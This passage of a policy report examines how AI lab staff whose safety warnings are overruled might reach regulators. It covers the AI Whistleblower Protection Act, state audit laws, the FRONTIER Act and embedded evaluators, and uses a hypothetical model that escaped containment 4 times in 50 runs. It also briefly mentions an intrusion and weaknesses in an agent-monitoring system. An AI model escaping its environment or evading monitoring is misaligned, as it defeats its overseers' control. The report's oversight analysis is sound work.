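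All of this would come too late to get the evaluation lead the delay she wanted. Before the release, her influence would depend on whether someone in the company, most likely a lawyer, anticipated a trial. After reading her report, a lawyer might tell the executives to run more tests before they sign, or might tell her to stop sending such reports by email.

If nobody is hurt, nobody can sue over an injury, and the company may have no duty to preserve the emails for a lawsuit it can't foresee. A shareholder who wanted to inspect board records would need some credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, and probably wouldn't know that the escapes had happened. The state's Attorney General could issue a subpoena, as Bonta did to OpenAI, but he would also need a reason to investigate.

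Discovery also does not protect the evaluation lead from retaliation. But if the company dismissed her and she sued, she could use discovery to request the managers' messages about her, which might reveal why it dismissed her.

The company could reduce its legal risk by asking her to send her next recommendation to its lawyers as part of a request for legal advice, which privilege would probably cover. It could also cancel the next set of trials.

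## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act: a proposed federal route for warnings

Lawsuits usually reveal safety warnings after someone has been hurt. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would protect people who take a warning to the government earlier, even if their company has broken no law. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic colleagues. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House version, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a briefing for employers. The senator's office said in a press release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that severance and nondisclosure agreements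 were discouraging AI staff from going to the federal government. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that Congress has often written whistleblower laws for one industry at a time, including nuclear energy in 1978 and later the airlines.

### What counts as a warning

The text of the bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), covers reports about:

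- a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The clause on dangers applies when an employer fails to respond properly to a danger, which closely fits a case where managers overrule an employee's finding. An employee who has reported a danger, asked for a delay and been refused can already show most of what the clause requires. An employee who calls an official before telling her managers may have a weaker case, because the company might not have known about the danger.

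She needs only a reasonable belief that the company is failing in this way. She keeps her protection even if investigators later decide that the company's response was adequate. But the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts would have to decide how to treat a manager who read the warning carefully and disagreed with it.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues report that courts have not required a looming catastrophe before such an employee may speak up. In a case brought by a dismissed chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An evaluation lead who knows a model's failure rate and release date can address at least the first two factors. The standard is much easier to meet than SB 53's catastrophic-risk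 threshold.

The bill sets no minimum for computing power or revenue. It would cover both a frontier developer and a hospital that uses a diagnostic model, but it excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors.

### Who may report, and to whom

The bill protects current and former employees and contractors, so it covers the hired testers whom SB 53 leaves out. All of these workers may report to "the appropriate regulatory official", the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation.

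The bill would also protect reports made inside the company, if they go to a supervisor or to someone the employee reasonably believes can investigate or act. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, protects people who report securities violations, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected violations to senior management and lost his job before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that he therefore wasn't covered by the act's protection against retaliation. An older law did protect internal reports, but with smaller remedies and shorter deadlines.

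The AI bill could protect the evaluation lead's first report to her managers, even if she had not contacted an outside authority.

The bill does not list journalists, the public or nonprofit evaluators such as METR as recipients. It also does not specify whether "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" must be American. A US employee who wrote to the EU's AI Office could argue that the phrase covers the office, but relying on a court to agree would be risky.

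### If the employer retaliates

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the procedure that already applies to airline whistleblowers. The burden of proof would shift to the employer in the same way as under SB 53. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and request a jury trial.

Under the airline procedure, an employee has only 90 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor, and the bill lets her go to court only after she has filed one. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for bringing claims, but that limit applies to the court action. An employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer before filing a complaint could therefore lose her case.

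An employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill doesn't mention equity, which OpenAI's departing staff stood to lose in 2024. However, it forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment, so a former employee whose company cancelled her vested shares over a report would have a good argument that the bill protects her.

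No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force the employee into private arbitration first. But the bill sets no penalty for a company that asks staff to sign a waiver anyway. The SEC can act against a company whose agreements discourage people from contacting the agency, even if no employee sues. Without a similar rule for AI, an employee who doesn't know that a clause is unenforceable may obey it.

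### No anonymous channel and no technical office

The bill protects people who report but creates no new place to send a report. It sets up no equivalent of the EU's anonymous inbox and no office that could judge a technical warning. It also doesn't identify the "appropriate regulatory official", which is a problem because LawAI found that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The bill gives no role to the Commerce Department's AI safety researchers, whom The Straits Times mentions in *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. An employee might end up explaining a containment failure to a congressional aide who can't tell whether 4 escapes in 50 runs is alarming.

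An employee could still write to an agency without giving her name. If her employer guessed who she was and dismissed her, she would have to show that it at least suspected her of writing, which is harder than producing a signed letter.

Sayidali and colleagues think current proposals get most of the basics right but don't address important pressures on staff. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) call for a central office with enough staff to sort through tips, a way to report anonymously, and advice for people unsure whether they have grounds to report. They also recommend paying whistleblowers.

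### Evidence on how people report

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project and one on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields, including whom the person told first and what happened afterwards. When the sources were unclear, Beri and Baker gave a range.

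| | Result among the 30 whistleblowers |
|---|---|
| First report stayed inside the organisation | 50 percent |
| Last report went outside the organisation | Over 80 percent |
| Reported anonymously | 13 percent |
| Suffered retaliation | 57 to 67 percent |
| Suffered harm to their career prospects | 43 to 57 percent |
| Had an apparent moral motive | At least 87 percent |
| Had a financial motive | 27 percent |

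The even split in first reports supports the bill's decision to protect internal warnings, because a law with Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower would have left half of these people unprotected when they first spoke up. The shift towards outside recipients also matches an earlier study of whistleblowing that Beri and Baker cite, so it probably isn't just a product of their sample.

The figure for anonymity is much less reliable. Reporters usually know the names of famous whistleblowers, and Beri and Baker warn that their 13 percent is unlikely to hold for whistleblowers in general. The sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how many gave up or how many would have reported if they could have stayed anonymous. Retaliation may be more common in the sample than elsewhere, because a dismissal makes a better news story, or less common, because people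 whose employers silenced them never made the lists.

Even if the sample were representative, many of its cases moved slowly compared with an AI release. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. That is prompt for a fraud that lasts several years, but an evaluation lead may have only two weeks before a launch.

#### What the SEC's programme adds

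Advocates most often want to copy the SEC's whistleblower programme. Beri and Baker cite SEC figures showing that it recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. The programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips. Whistleblowers with a lawyer can report anonymously and still claim an award, but they must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays.

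The AI bill offers no reward, as Legal 500 notes. Adding one would do little for warnings about lawful dangers, because a company that has broken no law pays no penalty for the whistleblower to share. The $4 billion also reflects the work of an agency with detailed rules to enforce and investigators who understand them. An AI office could copy the payments and the anonymous tips fairly quickly, but building the expertise would take longer.

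### Two departures in 2026

The bill would have helped differently in two disputes at leading AI companies. In the first, OpenAI dismissed the safety executive in January who had opposed launching an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues report that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for alleged discrimination, which she denies, and not for her objections.

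If the bill had been law, her objections to managers could have counted as protected reports, provided she reasonably believed that OpenAI was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger. The short gap between her objections and her dismissal would have helped her show that the two were connected. OpenAI would then have had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint anyway.

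This would at least have tested both accounts against evidence. The case might have been hard, because a company can resent an employee's objections and also receive a genuine complaint about her. Even if she had won, a judgment or settlement would probably have come long after the company decided whether to launch.

Her case also raises the question of how the law treats people whose job is to raise concerns. Federal employees who report wrongdoing as part of their normal duties have had to meet a higher standard of proof than other whistleblowers, according to a press release on Capitol Releases, and Grassley has introduced a separate bill to change this. The AI bill contains no such higher standard, but nearly everything an evaluation lead reports is part of her job, so a company might argue that she was doing her work rather than blowing the whistle. The bill could rule out that argument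 in one sentence.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly announced that he was leaving the AI industry and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead without acting responsibly. His allegations spread on X, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, wrote there that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Anthropic replied that it would keep testing its models aggressively and wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases.

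The Reuters report mentions no complaint to an authority, and the bill would not have protected Coxon's posts because the public is not on its list of recipients. Senators are on the list, but even if Coxon had sent the same message to one, Coxon might have struggled to show that a race between companies was a "specific" danger.

Yet his warning led lawmakers from both parties, including some who seldom take part in the debate, to call for new AI rules that week. Someone who wants to change the direction of a whole industry may reasonably prefer publicity to a confidential letter. But the calls for legislation didn't require anyone to examine a particular model, which is what the evaluation lead needs.

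### Objections to broad protection

Companies could object that the bill makes leaks more likely. An employee could tell any of the 535 voting members of Congress about a weakness in the protection of a model's weights, and the bill has no rules on how to send or store that information, which a foreign intelligence service would want. Supporters can answer that the bill protects only "lawful" acts and does not cover disclosures to the press. Those limits address deliberate leaks but not careless handling by a congressional office. A secure federal inbox would address that risk better than narrower protection would.

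Since 2016, federal law has shielded people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The AI bill calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation", but it forbids only retaliation against people who report it, so it is unclear whether the older shield would cover a warning about a lawful release. An employee could be protected from dismissal and still be sued over trade secrets. Congress could fix this by extending the shield to every report that the bill protects.

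Employers may also worry about weak claims. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could send a warning first, and her employer would then need clear and convincing evidence to defend the dismissal. Even a company that was in the right might settle to avoid a jury. The airline procedure allows an award of at most $1,000 against someone who files a frivolous complaint, which is unlikely to deter an employee with a large salary at stake. The requirement of a reasonable belief in a specific danger is a better filter, but an employer may have to pay lawyers before anyone applies it.

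The bill's breadth makes this worse, because it covers almost any employer that uses AI. Congress could limit the clause on dangers to the most capable models and still let employees everywhere report violations of law. That would answer much of the objection without weakening protection for safety staff at frontier developers. However, it would leave out a hospital employee who sees a diagnostic model failing.

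### The bill in Congress

The Senate committee responsible for the bill has shown little interest in it. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill's May 2025 referral to that committee as the latest action, and only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored the bill. This was despite a letter of support from 22 groups, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

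Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons therefore tried another route in June, proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on the original bill by covering contractors, but the original already does. They also point to the whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, but praise that draft with more reservations than the other two proposals.

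In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent. This procedure is quick, but any senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy* explains in a report on another bill. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

Other AI legislation met the same obstacle that month. Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He objected that an open-ended mandate might cover software that helps doctors check prescriptions. The whistleblower bill is also broad, but it would not require anyone to change a product.

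The defense bill has moved further but is not finished. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-November, the two chambers still had to negotiate a common text (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). In early December, those talks were in their final stage, and party leaders were considering combining the bill with a government funding package (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*).

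There was no final text at that point, so no one could say whether it would include the whistleblower amendment. AI provisions can attract powerful support. For example, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding restrictions on chip exports.

If the amendment is dropped and the original bill doesn't pass by early January, both will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Grassley will no longer chair his committee. The bill has had Democratic sponsors from the start, so they could reintroduce it. One of them, Amy Klobuchar, has also been writing a broader AI bill with the Republican Senate leader, John Thune.

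### The test example under the bill

Suppose the bill becomes law before the evaluation lead's managers reject her advice. It would then protect her if she reported that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Under a rule that protects only reports of a breach, she would have to find a law that the company had broken, which she probably couldn't do.

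She has a reasonable case. She can name the model, the 4 escapes in 50 runs and the release date. She doesn't have to predict more than 50 casualties, but she would also need to explain what the model could damage if it escaped from a customer's system, because a high chance of a harmless escape may not be a substantial danger.

She could also report before the release, when SB 53's protection for reporting a breach might not yet apply. She could argue that management's failure had already occurred when it read her report and refused the delay. Her original report would probably be protected too, even if she never contacted an official.

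However, the bill gives nobody the power to grant the delay. If the company had broken a law, the agency that enforces it could use its ordinary powers, but the agency would have little to enforce if the release were lawful. A senator could phone the chief executive, write a public letter or call a hearing, and any of these might persuade the company to wait. The evaluation lead would have to find a senator who understood the problem and acted within days.

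If her managers moved her to duller work afterwards, she could complain to the Department of Labor. Her complaint would be stronger if she had dated her warning and put it in writing, and could show that the managers knew about it when they moved her.

The company would have good reason to prepare its own record. Management could write that it had considered the escapes, added monitoring and accepted the remaining risk, and could later present this as an appropriate response. If the monitoring was real, she would have won at least some improvement. Management could also ask her to sign a note saying that the new measures addressed her concerns, which would make it much harder for her to claim later that she reasonably believed they did not.

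## Auditors and embedded evaluators: outsiders who can hear staff and must report

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee would still have to find the right official and explain the danger herself. An outside auditor or evaluator could do both for her. Auditors and evaluators read the company's records, talk to its staff and may have a duty to report serious problems, so the employee only has to answer their questions honestly.

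An outsider who talks to staff can also learn of advice that the evaluation lead gave only by phone, which a regulator who requests documents would miss.

This route's value depends on whether outsiders can interview staff in private and see drafts and rejected advice, and whether they must report to a regulator or the public. Of the five schemes under discussion or in force in early December 2026, only those in Illinois and California were law.

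| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | Access to staff | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Not mentioned | The company, which publishes a redacted report and sends it to the state |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, but audits are voluntary | Whatever the company agrees to | The company that orders the audit |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in House committees, with press reports of a rewrite | Yes | The Commerce Department and the company, at the same time |
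| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Unclear | The Commerce Department within 72 hours, if a listed risk is imminent |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, much like an employee's | The public every quarter, if companies adopt a September 2026 proposal |

### What staff will tell a reviewer

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, studied how an outsider could check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees may tell a reviewer about problems they had not told upper management. But they also list employee self-censorship as a practical obstacle. Employees whose managers won't listen may want to talk to a reviewer, but they may stay quiet if they fear for their jobs, because those same managers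 hired the reviewer.

Some of the paper's security advice could make staff more cautious. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies log which files a reviewer opens and escort reviewers around the building, and they expect that company lawyers may need to monitor access to sensitive information. Companies have good reason to take these precautions, since one study the paper cites counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. But the same log could also show managers that a reviewer opened the evaluation lead's memo an hour after meeting her.

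A law could let the company control what a reviewer takes out of the building while letting the reviewer choose which staff to meet and keep their answers confidential. Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act expressly guarantees staff a private interview. This matters because a company may brief employees beforehand, as Boeing's legal department did with some employees before the expert panel interviewed them.

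Homewood and colleagues also distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which is an assessment of whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. Suppose a framework lets management release a model after reviewing any escapes. A compliance reviewer need only confirm that management reviewed them, but an adequacy reviewer must judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. Staff whose managers overruled them without breaking a company rule therefore need an adequacy review.

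### Illinois: an annual audit of compliance

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law shares SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

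The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the company has substantially complied with the act's main duties, including the duty to follow the company's own framework. The report must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including how far the company has empowered the senior people responsible for them. A determined auditor could use that assessment to examine how managers treat safety advice, but the act doesn't specifically require this.

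The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. If the auditor is checking a particular release, this probably covers a memo advising against it, and perhaps earlier drafts. But the company may forbid note-taking and copying, and it is unclear whether the right to materials includes a right to question the person who wrote them.

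The company receives the finished report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask to see the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The auditor has no duty to contact them, even after finding something alarming.

Staff who confide in the auditor also take a risk. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill, an official text from before final passage, protects reports to the same recipients as SB 53, plus the emergency agency. The auditor is not on that list, although Illinois's general whistleblower law, which the bill preserves, might give the employee some protection.

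That version also sets a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to have an audit, or $3 million for a repeat violation. It has no separate penalty for withholding documents from the auditor. The Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary documents doesn't count, but would first have to learn that they were missing.

### California: rules for auditors whom nobody has to hire

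California has focused on who may conduct an audit. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, neither law requires an AI company to order an audit.

From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before selling audits in California that check whether an AI company's internal controls comply with state law. Auditors may not take a job if a financial or other interest would probably impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. A safety manager who leaves an AI company therefore can't return a few months later to audit her old department.

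The audit report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and how it could fix any deficiencies. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If those documents include notes of staff interviews, a plaintiff might later seek the notes from the auditor, even if the company has lost its own records.

SB 813 adds a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise. These organisations must report every year to the state and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding. Lawmakers could use these reports to spot an organisation that depends too heavily on AI companies, but summaries of methods don't reveal whether a particular company overruled its staff.

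SB 813 gives companies one reason to order an audit. If a company is sued over harm from an AI model, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. That could attract a careful company that expects a good result, but one whose managers have just overruled their evaluation lead may prefer not to create another document about that decision.

On 18 September, Newsom went further with Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some deadlines and told the state's Government Operations Agency to work with national experts on stronger measures. The agency was due to advise the governor by 16 November on placing verification organisations on site at frontier developers and having them check the companies' risk assessments. The order also asked for advice on extending incident reports to cover losses of control, which could close the gap that the Hugging Face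 intrusion exposed. The order did not itself put an evaluator inside any company.

### The FRONTIER Act: licensed assessors who report to Commerce

The strongest of the five schemes is still a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte, and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two levels of review. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, except that the auditor could also talk to personnel. Very large developers would also need an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

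Under the bill, the licensed assessor would carry out an adequacy review to judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Management could defend a risky release by pointing to large benefits, but it would have to persuade an assessor who doesn't work on the product.

The company must give the assessor timely access to people, systems and unredacted records. Any confidentiality rules must be narrow, and the assessor's report must describe every material limit on access. If the company insisted on having a lawyer at each interview, the assessor could report that to the government. Each day of a violation counts separately and can cost up to $1 million, so refusing access for 30 days could cost up to $30 million.

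Assessors would have to report on three timetables:

- At least every six months, they send a full report to Commerce and the company simultaneously.
- If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, they send a supplemental report within seven days.
- If they conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

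Commerce and the company receive each report at the same time, so managers can't edit the final version before officials see it. But the bill doesn't stop an assessor from showing managers a draft. Because the lead assessor must certify that the report omits no material information, an assessor who found the evaluation lead's objection convincing would have trouble leaving it out.

After a regular report, the company has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations. The assessor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate, which also goes to Commerce. Together, these documents resemble a dissent record, but because the assessor signs the objection, a staff member's overruled finding could reach the government without her name on it.

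The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's release or internal use for up to 45 days if the model appeared to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. After a fuller finding, the Secretary could issue a 90-day order and renew it. A serious but less urgent danger would not justify an order. Companies would have to respond to the assessor's recommendations, but the bill doesn't itself require companies to follow them. Commerce would write the rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

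The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53 does. The definition includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt, and the company must report such an incident to Commerce within 72 hours. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that an escape during a supervised test doesn't qualify.

The bill does not protect whistleblowers, and the list of recipients in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not include outside assessors. Officials can demand the assessor's supporting materials, which might include interview notes. Public versions of the reports may leave out personal details, but the company receives the full report. Unless assessors disguise their sources, managers may be able to identify them.

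If passed, the federal bill could also leave Illinois staff with less than they were promised. It would bar states from imposing their own new audit, transparency and incident-reporting duties, which would probably stop Illinois from enforcing its audit requirement before the first audit takes place. Smaller developers would still have an annual compliance audit under the bill, but not the tougher assessment.

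This may change. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues relayed a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author, was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly override only state laws that are weaker than it, and would require audits of systems in which AI helps build new models with little human involvement. Like the whistleblower bill, the original bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

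### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has privately shared its own proposal with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk", meaning a risk the bill lists. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also protect whistleblowers.

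Commerce's power to stop a model would be narrower. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, close and on the same scale as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. It would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

A judge could protect a company from a hasty or political order, which is a reasonable aim, but the threshold is high. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents the leading companies have recently disclosed caused damage on the required scale. Anthropic would have to follow the bill, so Congress should check whether the threshold suits the public as well as it suits the company.

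### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have already let outsiders examine their internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment, in which an independent evaluator gets access much like an employee's, usually in the company's offices.

In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Six days is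 also little time to win the trust of employees who may fear for their jobs.

The companies' chief executives then made broader promises. Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and planned to make the arrangement ongoing. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These pledges are voluntary, so neither executive has accepted a legal duty to admit a particular evaluator or keep one who becomes inconvenient.

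Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would make such arrangements more useful. Evaluators should work continuously and have the same access to information as comparable employees. They could draw on interviews, staff meetings, messaging channels and incident reports. The company should explain any refusal to share information. At least once a quarter, the evaluators should publish a detailed report that includes any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The company could remove sensitive details, but the evaluator would have the final say over the text and would state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions.

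Evaluators would give overruled staff another way to be heard. If an evaluator investigates an employee's concern and agrees with it, the evaluator can make a recommendation and publish it if the company does nothing. The employee doesn't need to appear in the report.

The proposal also sets out whom evaluators should approach:

1. They take their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, who is formally accountable for the company's response.
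2. They take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.
3. As the system matures, they take particularly serious concerns to a government body if these other routes have failed.

The first step achieves little if the senior employee is the person who overruled the finding. The second could help, because an evaluator can describe the problem to directors without going through the evaluation lead's managers. But the government hears last under this sequence, perhaps after the model is on sale. A deadline for each step would help, as would a right to skip a step when a release is days away.

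The proposal focuses on AI that companies use internally. It covers how companies monitor and restrict their agents and whether their models behave as intended. This scope clearly includes escapes from a test environment, but it might not include a decision to release a product. Evaluators could examine why managers rejected a delay only if the companies explicitly included release decisions.

### When the company chooses and pays the outsider

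The most serious objection is that the company usually chooses and pays the outsider. An evaluator who wants another contract may soften a finding or accept a weak explanation. Even one who takes no fee depends on the company's cooperation. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports licensed assessors, says the best small evaluation groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, "survive on whatever access they can negotiate".

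Accreditation can keep out people with obvious conflicts of interest. SB 315 bars the company and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act would go further by making assessors disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. But a company could still choose the most lenient licensed assessor. The bill also doesn't stop it from replacing an assessor after a harsh report, though Commerce could write rules against this.

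The bill does give assessors a reason to speak up. Commerce must revoke an assessor's licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. An assessor that hears about four unexplained escapes has good reason to record them, because it would lose every client if it lost its licence. This incentive works only if the failure comes to light. The bill also gives assessors immunity from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful.

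Rotating evaluators would give them less reason to please any one client. US law makes the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit step aside after five years, but neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. If rotation is frequent, however, staff may not confide in an evaluator they have just met, and each new evaluator needs time to learn the company's systems. There are also few qualified groups. Rotating individuals within a group would preserve more knowledge of the company's systems than replacing the whole group, though the group would still want to keep the contract.

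A duty to report probably helps overruled staff the most, because it applies even if the company chose the evaluator. A friendly assessor can still interpret "imminent" or "material" in the company's favour, but it can't lawfully conceal a problem it has recognised as serious. The duty may also make people at the company less open, as happened at Boeing. Limiting it to serious findings and refusals of access would leave more room for ordinary technical conversation.

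The better solution is for the regulator to assign assessors and pay them from fees it collects from developers. The FRONTIER Act already lets Commerce charge large developers fees to run its registration system, so Congress could extend that arrangement. Evaluators would still need the company's cooperation every day, but the company could no longer punish an unwelcome report by ending the contract.

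### The test example with an outside assessor

California's current rules are the weakest scheme for the evaluation lead because they don't require the company to hire an auditor. Her managers could reject her advice and release the model without any outsider asking her about it.

Illinois would require an audit from 2028, but the audit might happen months after the release. As under SB 53, much would depend on how specific the company's framework was. If its promise was vague, the auditor might never mention her advice. If the release broke a specific promise, the auditor would have to report the violation. The state and the public would then learn of the violation, subject to redactions, but too late for her to get the delay.

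She would do best under the FRONTIER Act if her company were large enough to need a licensed assessor. Suppose she tells the assessor about the escapes two weeks before the release. The assessor can inspect the logs, question the engineers and ask management why it won't wait. Suppose also that an earlier report had approved the company's safeguards. If the assessor concludes within a week that this approval no longer holds, the supplemental report must reach Commerce by release day.

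Commerce still might not be able to stop the release. Four escapes that harmed nobody may not show an imminent catastrophic risk, and the company would have another seven days to answer the supplemental report. But managers would know that Commerce would soon receive a signed criticism from someone they couldn't dismiss as a disgruntled employee, and that might persuade some of them to wait.

The company could try to keep the assessor away from her by supplying a list of approved interviewees. It could also leave the trials out of the files by calling them an informal experiment, or refuse to share a memo sent through its lawyers because sharing it might waive privilege. The assessor would have to report any refusal that materially limited the review, but couldn't report the absence of someone they had never heard of. They would need a complete list of the people who tested the model and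 the freedom to choose whom to interview.
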